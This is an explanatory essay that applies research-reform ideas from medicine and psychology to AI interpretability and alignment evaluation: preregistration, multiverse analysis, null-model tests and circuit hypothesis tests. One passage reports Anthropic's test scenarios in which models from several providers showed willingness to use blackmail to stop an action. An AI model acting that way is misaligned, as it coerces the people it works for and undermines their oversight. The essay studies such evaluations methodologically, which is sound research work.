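# Evidence standards for interpretability and alignment research, modelled on reforms in medicine and psychology

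## What are the reforms, and what problem were they meant to solve?

Interpretability is the study of which internal parts of an AI model carry a piece of information and how those parts turn an input into an output. An interpretability claim is a statement about what such a part represents or computes. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers or users intend, for example whether it deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Both kinds of research are young and have few settled methods, so two careful teams can set up the same study differently and get different answers.

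Psychology and medicine faced a similar problem earlier. In 2011, three psychologists showed that ordinary research practices, without fraud, could produce seemingly good evidence for a claim that cannot be true. Over the next few years, large teams repeated published experiments and often failed to reproduce the results. Medicine already had public registers of clinical trials; the American one, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. The two fields adopted reforms including reporting guidelines, preregistration, registered reports and multiverse analysis, which address different ways a wrong result can look right.

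### Two running examples

The interpretability example concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how it completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The model has 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. The paper claims that 26 of them do most of this task. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

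Researchers support such claims with a few methods. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites those activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature matches one concept a person can name. In activation patching, researchers run the model on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and observe how the output changes. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a particular task. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) orders these methods by what researchers can learn from them: probing can show that a model encodes a property, patching can show that a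 component causes a behaviour, and circuit analysis aims to identify the algorithm itself.

To test their circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output on sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name repeats but keeps the grammar. They then measured the gap between the model's raw scores for "Mary" and "John". The gap averaged 3.56 in the intact model and changed by 0.46, or 13%, after the replacement. Their headline figure, that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, comes from this result.

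The alignment evaluation is a set of experiments on "agentic misalignment" by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's published account of them. Anthropic gave models from several companies autonomy in test scenarios and put obstacles in the way of their goals. In one scenario, a model could use blackmail to stop an action someone was about to take. Models from every major provider in the test showed "at least some willingness" to act harmfully. Anthropic interpreted this consistency across providers as a sign of a fundamental risk, but said it knew of no such case in real use.

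### Researcher degrees of freedom

Each study involved decisions that could reasonably have gone another way, which *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) called researcher degrees of freedom. Its everyday example is how to treat reaction times that look too fast to be real. In roughly 30 articles from one journal, some researchers discarded responses under 100 milliseconds, while others used cutoffs of 150, 200 or 300, or dropped the fastest 2.5%. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher can defend any of them.

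For circuits, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six such choices:

- how finely to divide the model into parts
- whether to intervene on components, on single connections or on whole paths
- what value to put in place of the original activation
- which word positions to alter
- whether to destroy the right signal or restore it
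- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same combination of choices. Researchers also have to choose how to measure success. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, whereas *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports about 80% accuracy for the same model on the same task. The difference is probably due to the scoring rule or the prompts, but a reader who saw only one of the figures would have no reason to suspect a discrepancy.

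Evaluations involve at least as many choices. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) includes the wording of the prompt, the model and its version, the randomness settings, the rule for retrying failed runs, and the treatment of refusals. In the blackmail scenario, researchers must also decide whether a veiled hint counts as blackmail. Vaccaro points out that another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas the expense of recruiting people somewhat limits how often a psychologist can try again.

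This freedom does harm when researchers choose an analysis for the result it gives. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the wanted result, then reporting that one. It is named after the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if no effect exists. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p falls below 0.05. Kerr's *HARKing* (1998) defines hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, as presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them. Wang and colleagues avoided this. When they knocked out the heads that copy the name, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They reported this as a surprise and called the replacements backup heads. Claiming to have predicted them would have made the paper look stronger while weakening its evidence.

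Researchers disagree about how much damage HARKing does. *The Costs of HARKing* argues that critics have blamed it for harms that have other causes or lack evidence, and that it is too early to blame it for low replication rates. Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published while negative ones are not, is better documented. *Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological Science* (Nosek, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2022) reports that the typical published psychology study had less than a 50% chance of detecting the effect it looked for, yet at least 90% of primary outcomes were statistically significant. Those two facts are hard to reconcile unless negative results went unpublished or researchers reworked their data until the results were positive.

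### How true reports can support a false result

Simmons and colleagues used an experiment on students to show that flexible data collection and analysis can make an impossible effect statistically significant. Participants who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than participants who heard a different song (p = 0.040). The short report of this result was accurate, but it left out that the team had recruited 34 students rather than 20, played a third song to some of them, checked for significance after about every ten participants, and collected a dozen or so measures. The analysis also adjusted for the age of each participant's father. Without that adjustment, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.33).

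They also simulated 15,000 data sets with no real effect and counted how often a researcher with some freedom would find at least one significant result.

| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate (nominally 5%) |
|---|---|
| Test two related measures and their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten observations per group if the initial test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or test its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
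| Drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| Choose among measures and add observations | 14.4% |
| Choose among measures, add observations and use gender | 30.9% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

### The arithmetic of false findings

Running more tests raises the chance of a false positive, even if the researcher is unbiased. When no effect exists, a test at the 5% level comes out negative 95% of the time. The chance that twenty independent tests all come out negative is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so a researcher who runs twenty has about a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The chance grows more slowly for alternative analyses of one data set because they overlap. Three independent tests would give 14.3%, but the three overlapping tests in the table's first row gave 9.5%.

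Readers want to know what share of a field's positive results are true. Dingledine (2018), in *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?*, works through a case with 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If the experiments have 80% power, meaning that they detect a true effect 80% of the time, they find 80 of the 100 true effects. They also give positive results for 5% of the 900 false hypotheses, or 45. So 80 of the 125 positive results are correct, or 64%. With 30% power, there are 30 true positives and the same 45 false ones, and the share falls to 40%.

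If flexible analysis raises the false positive rate from 5% to 30%, about the rate in the simulations that combined three freedoms, the 900 false hypotheses yield 270 false positives. If the number of true positives stays at 80, only 23% of the positive results are correct. Flexible analysis also detects some true effects that a strict analysis would miss, but there are only 20 of those to find.

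Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the general formula. Let R be the ratio of true to false hypotheses in a field, α the error rate and 1 − β the power. The share of positive findings that are true is then

(1 − β)R / (R − βR + α).

With R = 100/900, α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, this gives the 64% above. Ioannidis adds a term u for bias, the proportion of otherwise negative analyses that are reported as findings. A false positive rate of 30% corresponds to a u of about 0.26. The same u also turns about five of the 20 missed true effects into positives, so 85 of the 355 findings are correct, or 24%.

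The title of that paper is stronger than the formula alone supports, because the result depends on values of R and u that nobody has measured for most fields. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply with the same main title, agree that false claims are more common than many suspect but find the proof partly circular. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, makes the more modest claim that anyone who treats p = 0.05 as a discovery will be wrong at least 30% of the time.

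The calculation applies only partly to AI research. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences, a sample large enough that chance hardly matters. The greater risk in a circuit study comes from searching through many attention heads and possible explanations, and from choosing the test. In 2005, Ioannidis gave artificial intelligence as an example of a field with unsettled methods where researchers report only the "best" results. An evaluation that samples a few dozen replies to each prompt is closer to a psychology experiment, and the calculation applies to it almost unchanged.

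### The replications of 2015

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) is the best-known early measurement of how often published psychology findings replicate. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. They used the original materials where they could, asked the original researchers to review the plans, and registered each protocol publicly before starting.

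Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the replications (35 of 97). If every original effect had been real and of the reported size, about 89 replications should have succeeded. The average effect shrank by half, from a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20. Half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter in social psychology. Findings with stronger original evidence replicated more often: 20 of 32 with p below 0.001 did, but only 2 of 11 with p above 0.04.

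A failed replication does not prove the original finding false, since an unnoticed difference in the participants or the setting may have affected the result. The replication rate also depends on the criterion used. When the contributors pooled original and new data, 68% of the effects remained significant, but that figure assumes the original results were unbiased, which is in doubt. Still, the effects generally halved, as one would expect if journals had printed the lucky results, and the contributors consider publication and reporting bias a plausible explanation. The problem also extended beyond the three journals. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes a much larger programme in which 49% of 164 papers from across the social sciences replicated.

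### What each reform is aimed at

A reporting guideline lists what a given type of paper must state, so that researchers disclose choices they might otherwise leave out. Simmons and colleagues proposed a short one for psychology. Authors must decide in advance when to stop collecting data and report that rule. They must collect at least 20 observations per group or justify a smaller number, and list every variable and experimental condition. If they exclude observations or adjust for another variable, they must also report the result without that step. Simmons and colleagues judged that a Beatles paper that followed these rules would be "all but impossible to publish". An equivalent guideline for circuits would require authors to state at least the six choices that Miller and colleagues list. Simmons and colleagues concede that such a guideline cannot reveal studies that nobody wrote up.

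Preregistration is a dated public record of hypotheses and methods, made before the data exist or before anyone has examined them. It is meant to curb p-hacking and HARKing by letting readers compare the paper with the record. It also leaves a record of studies that are never published. How much it constrains researchers depends on how detailed it is. If researchers preregister only that they will test "whether models resort to blackmail", they leave nearly every choice open. A pre-analysis plan, which a preregistration may or may not include, settles those choices by stating the exact analyses to be run, including the models, the prompt, the number of samples and the definition of blackmail.

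Registered reports are meant to reduce publication bias. The journal reviews the question and methods and accepts the paper in principle before the results are known, so it cannot reject the paper for a negative result. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, recommend the format to machine learning researchers, partly because the team receives criticism before it has paid for the computing.

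Even with these reforms, a result can depend on one arbitrary decision. A team can preregister a single way of knocking out heads, follow it exactly, and never learn that another reasonable way gives a different figure. A multiverse analysis addresses this by running every reasonable combination of analysis choices and reporting all the results. Researchers still have to judge which combinations are reasonable, but others can see and dispute that judgement.

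### Reproducibility, robustness and replicability

Researchers have used "reproducibility" and "replicability" loosely. "Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science" (2015) measured what most would now call replicability. Nosek and colleagues call a finding reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same result, robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data also give it, and replicable if it appears again in new data. The Center for Open Science uses the same definitions.

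For the "Mary and John" circuit, a reproducibility check means running the published code on the same sentences. Replacing activations with zeros instead of averages would be a test of robustness. (Wang and colleagues tried zeros, found the results noisy, and explained why they preferred averages.) Replication would need new sentences. For the blackmail evaluation, it is less clear whether new data means new replies to the same prompt or a new scenario. Nosek and colleagues offer a workable rule, which counts a study as a replication if researchers believe that its differences from the original are irrelevant to the finding, so that a negative outcome would lower their confidence in the finding. Under this rule, new replies are enough to replicate a claim about one prompt, but replicating a claim about a fundamental risk from AI agents requires a new scenario.

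Nosek and colleagues warn that a finding can pass all three checks and still be invalid, because the measurement may not capture what the researchers think it captures. In interpretability, this can happen when patching changes a model's answer through a route that the model did not use before the researchers intervened, a case described in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026). Anyone who repeats that experiment will get the same effect and draw the same wrong conclusion about how the model works.

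## How do plausible interpretability findings turn out to be wrong, and what would test for it?

One way to catch a wrong explanation is to run the same method on a network for which the explanation cannot be true. The simplest such network is an untrained one, which has the same structure as a trained network but still has random weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

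Saliency maps, an early way to explain image classifiers, colour each pixel of a picture by how much it affects the classifier's answer. If the classifier answers "dog" and the bright pixels cover the dog, the classifier seems to rely on the right part of the picture.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and redrew the saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image influenced the classifier's output. The maps could still look plausible, and Méloux and colleagues (2025) cite this result as an early warning in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. If a map from a randomised network outlines a dog, it cannot be showing what the network learned about dogs in training. The outline probably comes from the picture, which has the same edges whichever network processes it. Researchers who judged maps by eye had little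 chance of noticing the problem, because they would also expect a good explanation to trace the dog.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied them to transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) with random weights, and still obtained features that looked interpretable (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). Because an autoencoder can have many thousands of features, researchers often have a language model describe what each one responds to, then score how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other text. The paper reports that these scores do not distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

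A likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about the words it receives. If a feature in such a network responds to the word "Tuesday", its description will be accurate and its score high, even though the network has learned nothing about days of the week. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, although the features of trained models may still be meaningful.

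*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the autoencoder. Autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values scored about as well on interpretability as fully trained ones. An autoencoder can therefore score well even if the model is untrained or the autoencoder itself is only partly trained.

### Patching a pathway the model does not normally use

Saliency maps and autoencoders describe a network without changing its activations. In activation patching, researchers change an activation and see whether the answer changes. Although this seems safer, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that it can also mislead when researchers patch only part of an activation.

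Researchers can treat the numbers in a component's activation as a point in a space with many dimensions. They often suspect that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space rather than to any single number. To patch along a direction, they run the model on two inputs, A and B, and measure how far each activation lies along it. They then shift B's activation along the direction until it matches A's:

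patched activation = act_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Here v is a unit vector along the direction, and p_A and p_B are the projections of the two activations onto it. The patch leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. Researchers can find v with distributed alignment search, which adjusts the direction step by step until patching along it has the desired effect on the model's output.

The patch works only if the two inputs differ along v and movement along v can change the output. A direction that carries the model's own signal meets both conditions. But the search can also find a direction that meets them by combining two unrelated directions. The inputs differ along the first, but no later part of the model uses the difference, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second could change the output but is "dormant", meaning that it hardly varies on normal inputs. When researchers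 patch along the diagonal between the two, the difference in the disconnected direction pushes the activation along the dormant one.

Their smallest example is a network that returns whatever number it receives. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x. The output is zero times the first unit, plus twice the second, plus the third. Suppose a researcher runs it on 1, so that the units hold (1, 0, 1), and patches in activations from a run on 5, where they hold (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected, since the signal passes through that unit.

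Patching along the diagonal between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. Yet the first unit never affects the output, and the second is always zero when the network runs normally. Anyone who looked only at the output would conclude that these two units carry the signal.

Makelov and colleagues then found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, some attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence, and later heads use this to pick the other name. A block of ordinary neurons in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction in this block that seemed to carry the repeated name's position. Patching along that direction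 reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but patching the whole block increased the preference by 8%.

To see why, the team split the direction into a part that can affect later computation and a part that can't. The block's output weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on anything later. If the direction carried the model's own signal, removing the part in those dimensions should make little difference, but it cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. When they ran the same check on a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.) The check therefore separated the two cases, and the team did not reject patching directions altogether.

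### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called the layer 8 result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They repeated the experiment and got much the same numbers, so the disagreement is about how to interpret them.

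They argue that a direction can carry a real signal even if part of it lies in dimensions that later layers ignore, because activations naturally vary in those dimensions too. For example, they apply the check to the third unit of the small network, which does carry the signal. After they remove the ignored part of its direction, patching gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would count this genuine route as an illusion.

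That figure depends on the vector's length. Removing part of a vector shortens it, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale it, although the patching formula assumes a length of one. With the length restored, the output is 5 again. They expected rescaling to strengthen their case, but here it removes the discrepancy. It also removes the discrepancy for the misleading diagonal, because the network has only one output and only one direction affects it. The check therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, so the example cannot settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues had already called the distinction artificial in their toy network.

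The objections to the experiments on real models are stronger. Patching along the layer 8 direction changed which name GPT-2 preferred in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They add that the percentage fall in preference can exaggerate an effect. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and patching lowers this to 0.5025, the preference has fallen by about 50% but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point. They argue that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

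Makelov and colleagues also reported illusions when studying how a larger model, GPT-2 XL, recalls facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a search can easily find a direction that produces one fixed answer, and that researchers should test a fitted direction on examples they did not use to fit it, which is a basic rule of machine learning.

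The remaining disagreement depends on what a researcher claims. To show that the model uses a direction on ordinary inputs, a researcher must rule out hidden pathways. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant and colleagues, 2025) uses this term for a unit, direction or small circuit that is inactive on normal inputs but influences the output once researchers intervene. This check is unnecessary if the claim is only that the direction can control the model's answer, since that claim holds whichever route the effect takes.

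### How often patching takes the wrong route

In an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance which successful patches use a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted such pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Without patching, the pathways stayed off on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. After a successful patch, they could disable the pathways and measure how much of the effect disappeared.

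A search that rewards only the effect on a model's output will use whichever route produces that effect most easily. Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models that contained planted pathways. In one task, the models had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". For three of the four kinds of pathway, between 81% and 100% of the successful patches got more than half of their effect from the planted route. The search made much less use of the fourth kind, which kept every neuron within its normal range of activity. On a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", the search in GPT-2 mostly didn't use the planted pathways, probably because the model's own signal was strong.

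Checking whether a patched activation looks unusual may not reveal that the patch used the wrong route. On the pronoun task, two common measures of distance from normal activations did worse than guessing at identifying such patches, because their activations tended to be closer to normal than those from genuine successes. Liu and Chen had better results in GPT-2 when they changed the search to penalise directions that caused abnormal activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mainly on the three more visible kinds of pathway fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

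Planted pathways cannot show how often such routes occur naturally, so to estimate that, Liu and Chen counted how many successful patches in unmodified models depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. For standard kinds of patching, the share was at most 0.8% in any model and task. But when they barred the search in Qwen2.5-7B from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of the patches that still succeeded on the "is" or "are" task depended heavily on such neurons (49 of 154 in one version). They call these cases candidates because they could not confirm the cause without a planted pathway.

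The low figure of 0.8% may also leave out cases that the check misses. When Liu and Chen ran the same check on planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of the wrong-route successes that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those in which each neuron stayed within range and only the combination was abnormal. Their study supports Makelov and colleagues' warning about searches that optimise for an effect. It also gives some support to Wu and colleagues' doubts about the evidence from real models, at least for pathways that the check can detect.

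### Two explanations of one mechanism

Sometimes two teams explain the same mechanism in incompatible ways. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) both studied small networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group. For example, the ways to reorder five objects form a group, and combining two of them means doing one reordering after the other. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices, while Stander and colleagues concluded that the networks use cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that a group can be divided into.

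*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue for better auditing. Both papers passed peer review and looked credible. A third paper, from 2025, brought the two accounts into one framework and found each partly correct. The original results also could not be compared directly because the two papers used different methods.

Comparison with a random network would not have helped choose between the two explanations. Both teams studied networks that had learned the task, and both could have shown that their explanation fitted a trained network better than an untrained one. Choosing between two explanations that both fit requires an experiment for which they predict different results, and for some pairs the available evidence includes no such experiment (non-identifiability).

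### The dead salmon and the null-model test

The name of Méloux and colleagues' paper comes from a 2009 neuroscience study. Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Functional MRI estimates activity in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. A standard analysis of the time, which tested each voxel separately, found voxels in the salmon that were significantly related to what the photographs showed.

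The false positives came from running so many tests. At the 5% level, about 500 of 10,000 unresponsive voxels will look significant by chance. Statisticians have long had corrections for this, which require stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. The salmon scan showed neuroscientists that leaving out the correction can produce false findings.

Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with the language model BERT. They gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked for correlations between its activations and whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant before correcting for multiple tests. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations but not the probe's result, because the probe really could predict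 sentiment. The mistake would be to attribute its success to something BERT had learned, since the weights were random.

The remedy they propose is to compare the trained model with null models instead of with chance. A null model is a system that is known to lack the mechanism in question, such as the same network with random weights. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy or how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.
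2. Apply the method to the real model and record the score.
3. Create B null models, apply the whole method to each one from the beginning, and record their scores.
4. Count how many null models score at least as high as the real model.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of nulls scoring at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe reaches 85% accuracy on the real model, and 3 of 100 null models reach 85% or more. Then p = (1 + 3) / (100 + 1) = 4/101, or about 0.04. If no null model reaches 85%, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

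The formula treats the real model as one more entry in the ranking. If it were no different from the nulls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 101 places, so it would finish in the top four with probability 4/101. Adding one to the top and bottom of the fraction also prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of comparisons could justify. With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to give a result below 0.05.

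Repeating the whole method on null models matters most when the method involves a search. If a researcher tries many directions and reports the best one, part of its score comes from the search. A fair comparison runs the same search on every null model. This also partly accounts for the researcher's freedom of choice, because a procedure flexible enough to find a pattern in the real model gets the same opportunity to find one in a random network.

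The test does not correct for multiple comparisons, the problem that the dead salmon study demonstrated. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, so a researcher who tests each one has 12 chances of a false positive. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by 12, which lowers it to about 0.0042. With 100 null models, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.0099, so no layer could pass. The researcher would need at least 239 null models.

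### Three experiments with probes

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, each with 100 null models. They evaluated every probe with ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine.

In the first experiment, the probes predicted whether each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative, using BERT's activations averaged over the words in the sentence. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from randomly initialised copies at any layer. The trained model's advantage over the copies grew in the later layers, so a larger study might find a difference there.

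In the second experiment, the team trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, on individual words from 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, in line with earlier research, and only those layers did significantly better than the random networks. Their advantage over the random networks was still much smaller than their advantage over a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

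The third experiment re-examined a claim by Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) that language models represent space and time. The team averaged the activations of a small model, Pythia-160m, over the words in each place name and trained probes to predict the place's latitude and longitude. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe accounts for. Here, the null models kept Pythia's trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers the model first uses to represent each word or part of a word, and had random weights only in the layers above.

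The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings, and by the end of the network the trained model was ahead of the nulls by about 25 times the spread among them. These results support a weaker version of the original claim. Pythia's layers do add to its representation of where places are, but the probe can already recover much of this information from the embeddings.

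### What different null models can show

Méloux and colleagues randomised all of BERT in the sentiment and parts-of-speech experiments, but kept Pythia's embeddings in the geography experiment. This choice affects what a positive result means. They list several kinds of null model and ask researchers to report which one they used.

| Null model | What a better score for the real model would suggest |
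|---|---|
| All weights random | Training contributed to the result |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| One block of layers random, the rest trained | That block contributes to the result |
| Activations rotated in a random direction | The result depends on particular neurons, and not only on the information they hold together |
| The same model earlier in training | The result depends on something learned later |
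| Real model, shuffled labels | The activations are related to the property at all |

Some null models are useless for some methods. A rotation mixes the activations of all the neurons but loses no information, and a linear probe can learn to undo it. The probe therefore scores about the same before and after the rotation, so the comparison can never favour the trained model. The same null model would suit a claim that a particular neuron detects a particular concept. Shuffled labels are too weak a baseline for a probing study, because even a probe on a completely random BERT would do better with the real labels than with shuffled ones, as the film reviews showed.

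Failing the test means that the probes' success is not evidence that the trained layers computed the information. The information was still present, since the probes could predict sentiment from both the trained BERT and the random networks. Even a random network gives each word its own pattern of numbers, and a probe with enough labelled reviews can learn which patterns go with words like "awful". Méloux and colleagues make the same point about parts of speech, noting that much of the information is available in the word embeddings and survives random layers. They suggest adding a contrasting task in which a probe could not read the answer from the individual words.

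In the geography experiment, a failure would have meant even less, because the null models kept the trained embeddings and so contained everything Pythia had learned about individual place names. If the probe had done equally well on Pythia and the null models, that would have shown only that the layers above the embeddings added nothing the probe could use.

Passing the test makes it unlikely that an untrained network would have given the same result, but a probe that passes still shows only that the model encodes a property, not that the model uses it. The test would have exposed the problem with the saliency maps and the autoencoder scores, which looked the same without training. It would not by itself expose a hidden pathway in a trained model, which requires checks like those of Makelov and colleagues or Liu and Chen.

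### Tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) compares a proposed circuit with other parts of the same trained model. It sets three strict tests based on what an ideal circuit would do.

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to do better on a random example. The test allows some tolerance, so the circuit may win between 40% and 60% of the time.
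- Independence: once the researchers knock out the circuit, the performance of what is left should bear no relation to the performance of the full model. If it does, some relevant information lies outside the circuit.
- Minimality: every edge in the circuit should matter. To see what an unnecessary edge looks like, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its edges and record how little changes. They then compare each real edge with thousands of these.

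They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from networks that researchers had built to carry out a known program, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models. The induction circuit continues a repeated pattern, such as by completing "Durs" with "ley" when "Dursley" appeared earlier. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of computer code. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The fourth was Wang and colleagues' circuit for "Mary and John".

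| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| "Mary and John" | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Both circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test, while the two that passed at least one came from much smaller models. The "Mary and John" circuit's failure on equivalence is unsurprising, since Wang and colleagues claimed to recover only 87% of the model's performance. The minimality result is more informative, because Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of that circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

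Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they assume the circuit is ideal unless the data show otherwise. A small or noisy data set therefore makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. The null-model test requires the data to support the researcher's claim, so weak data make it harder to pass.

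Shi and colleagues also ran two less demanding tests, comparing each circuit with 100 random circuits from the same model. The sufficiency test checked which reproduced the model's behaviour better. The "Mary and John" and greater-than circuits beat even random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, while the induction and docstring circuits beat those containing 30%. All four are therefore far better than random circuits, although none is ideal.

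To test partial necessity, they compared the damage from knocking out the proposed circuit with the damage from knocking out a random circuit of the same size. All four proposed circuits mattered more than random circuits drawn from outside them, but the docstring circuit did not matter more than random circuits drawn from the whole model. Oddly, in the "Mary and John" and greater-than tasks, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the proposed circuit alone. This happened when they replaced activations with those from a slightly altered sentence, but not when they used zeros. They concluded that knockout damage is not enough to judge a circuit by.

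Comparing a circuit with random parts of the same model does not correct for how the circuit was chosen. Researchers search for the parts that best reproduce a behaviour, while the random circuits aren't selected for anything, so the proposed circuit would have an advantage even if the search had mostly fitted quirks of the test sentences. Méloux and colleagues correct for this by repeating the search on each null model, which is practical when a program does the searching. Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads largely by hand, and few teams would repeat that work on 20 random networks.

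## What would a reporting guideline for interpretability and alignment evaluation papers require?

Readers need to know how the researchers searched and what they discarded to judge how far the search favoured the circuit it found. Nothing currently requires papers to report this. Medicine had a similar problem with clinical trials and responded with CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a guideline that lists what every report of a randomised trial should contain.

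### How medicine built CONSORT

CONSORT first appeared in 1996 and was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, describe how they produced the latest version. They drew up a list of possible changes from published criticisms of the 2010 version and research on what biases trial results. In an online survey, 317 people rated each proposed item on a five-point scale. Most were statisticians or other methods specialists, but others included clinicians, journal editors and 17 patient representatives. After three rounds, 30 experts debated the items for two days, and a smaller group settled the wording.

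The 2025 version has 30 items and a diagram. Authors are meant to submit their manuscript with a checklist showing where it covers each item, so that editors and reviewers can look for gaps. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, gives the reason for each item and examples of good reporting. Extensions cover less common designs, such as trials that randomise whole clinics instead of individual patients.

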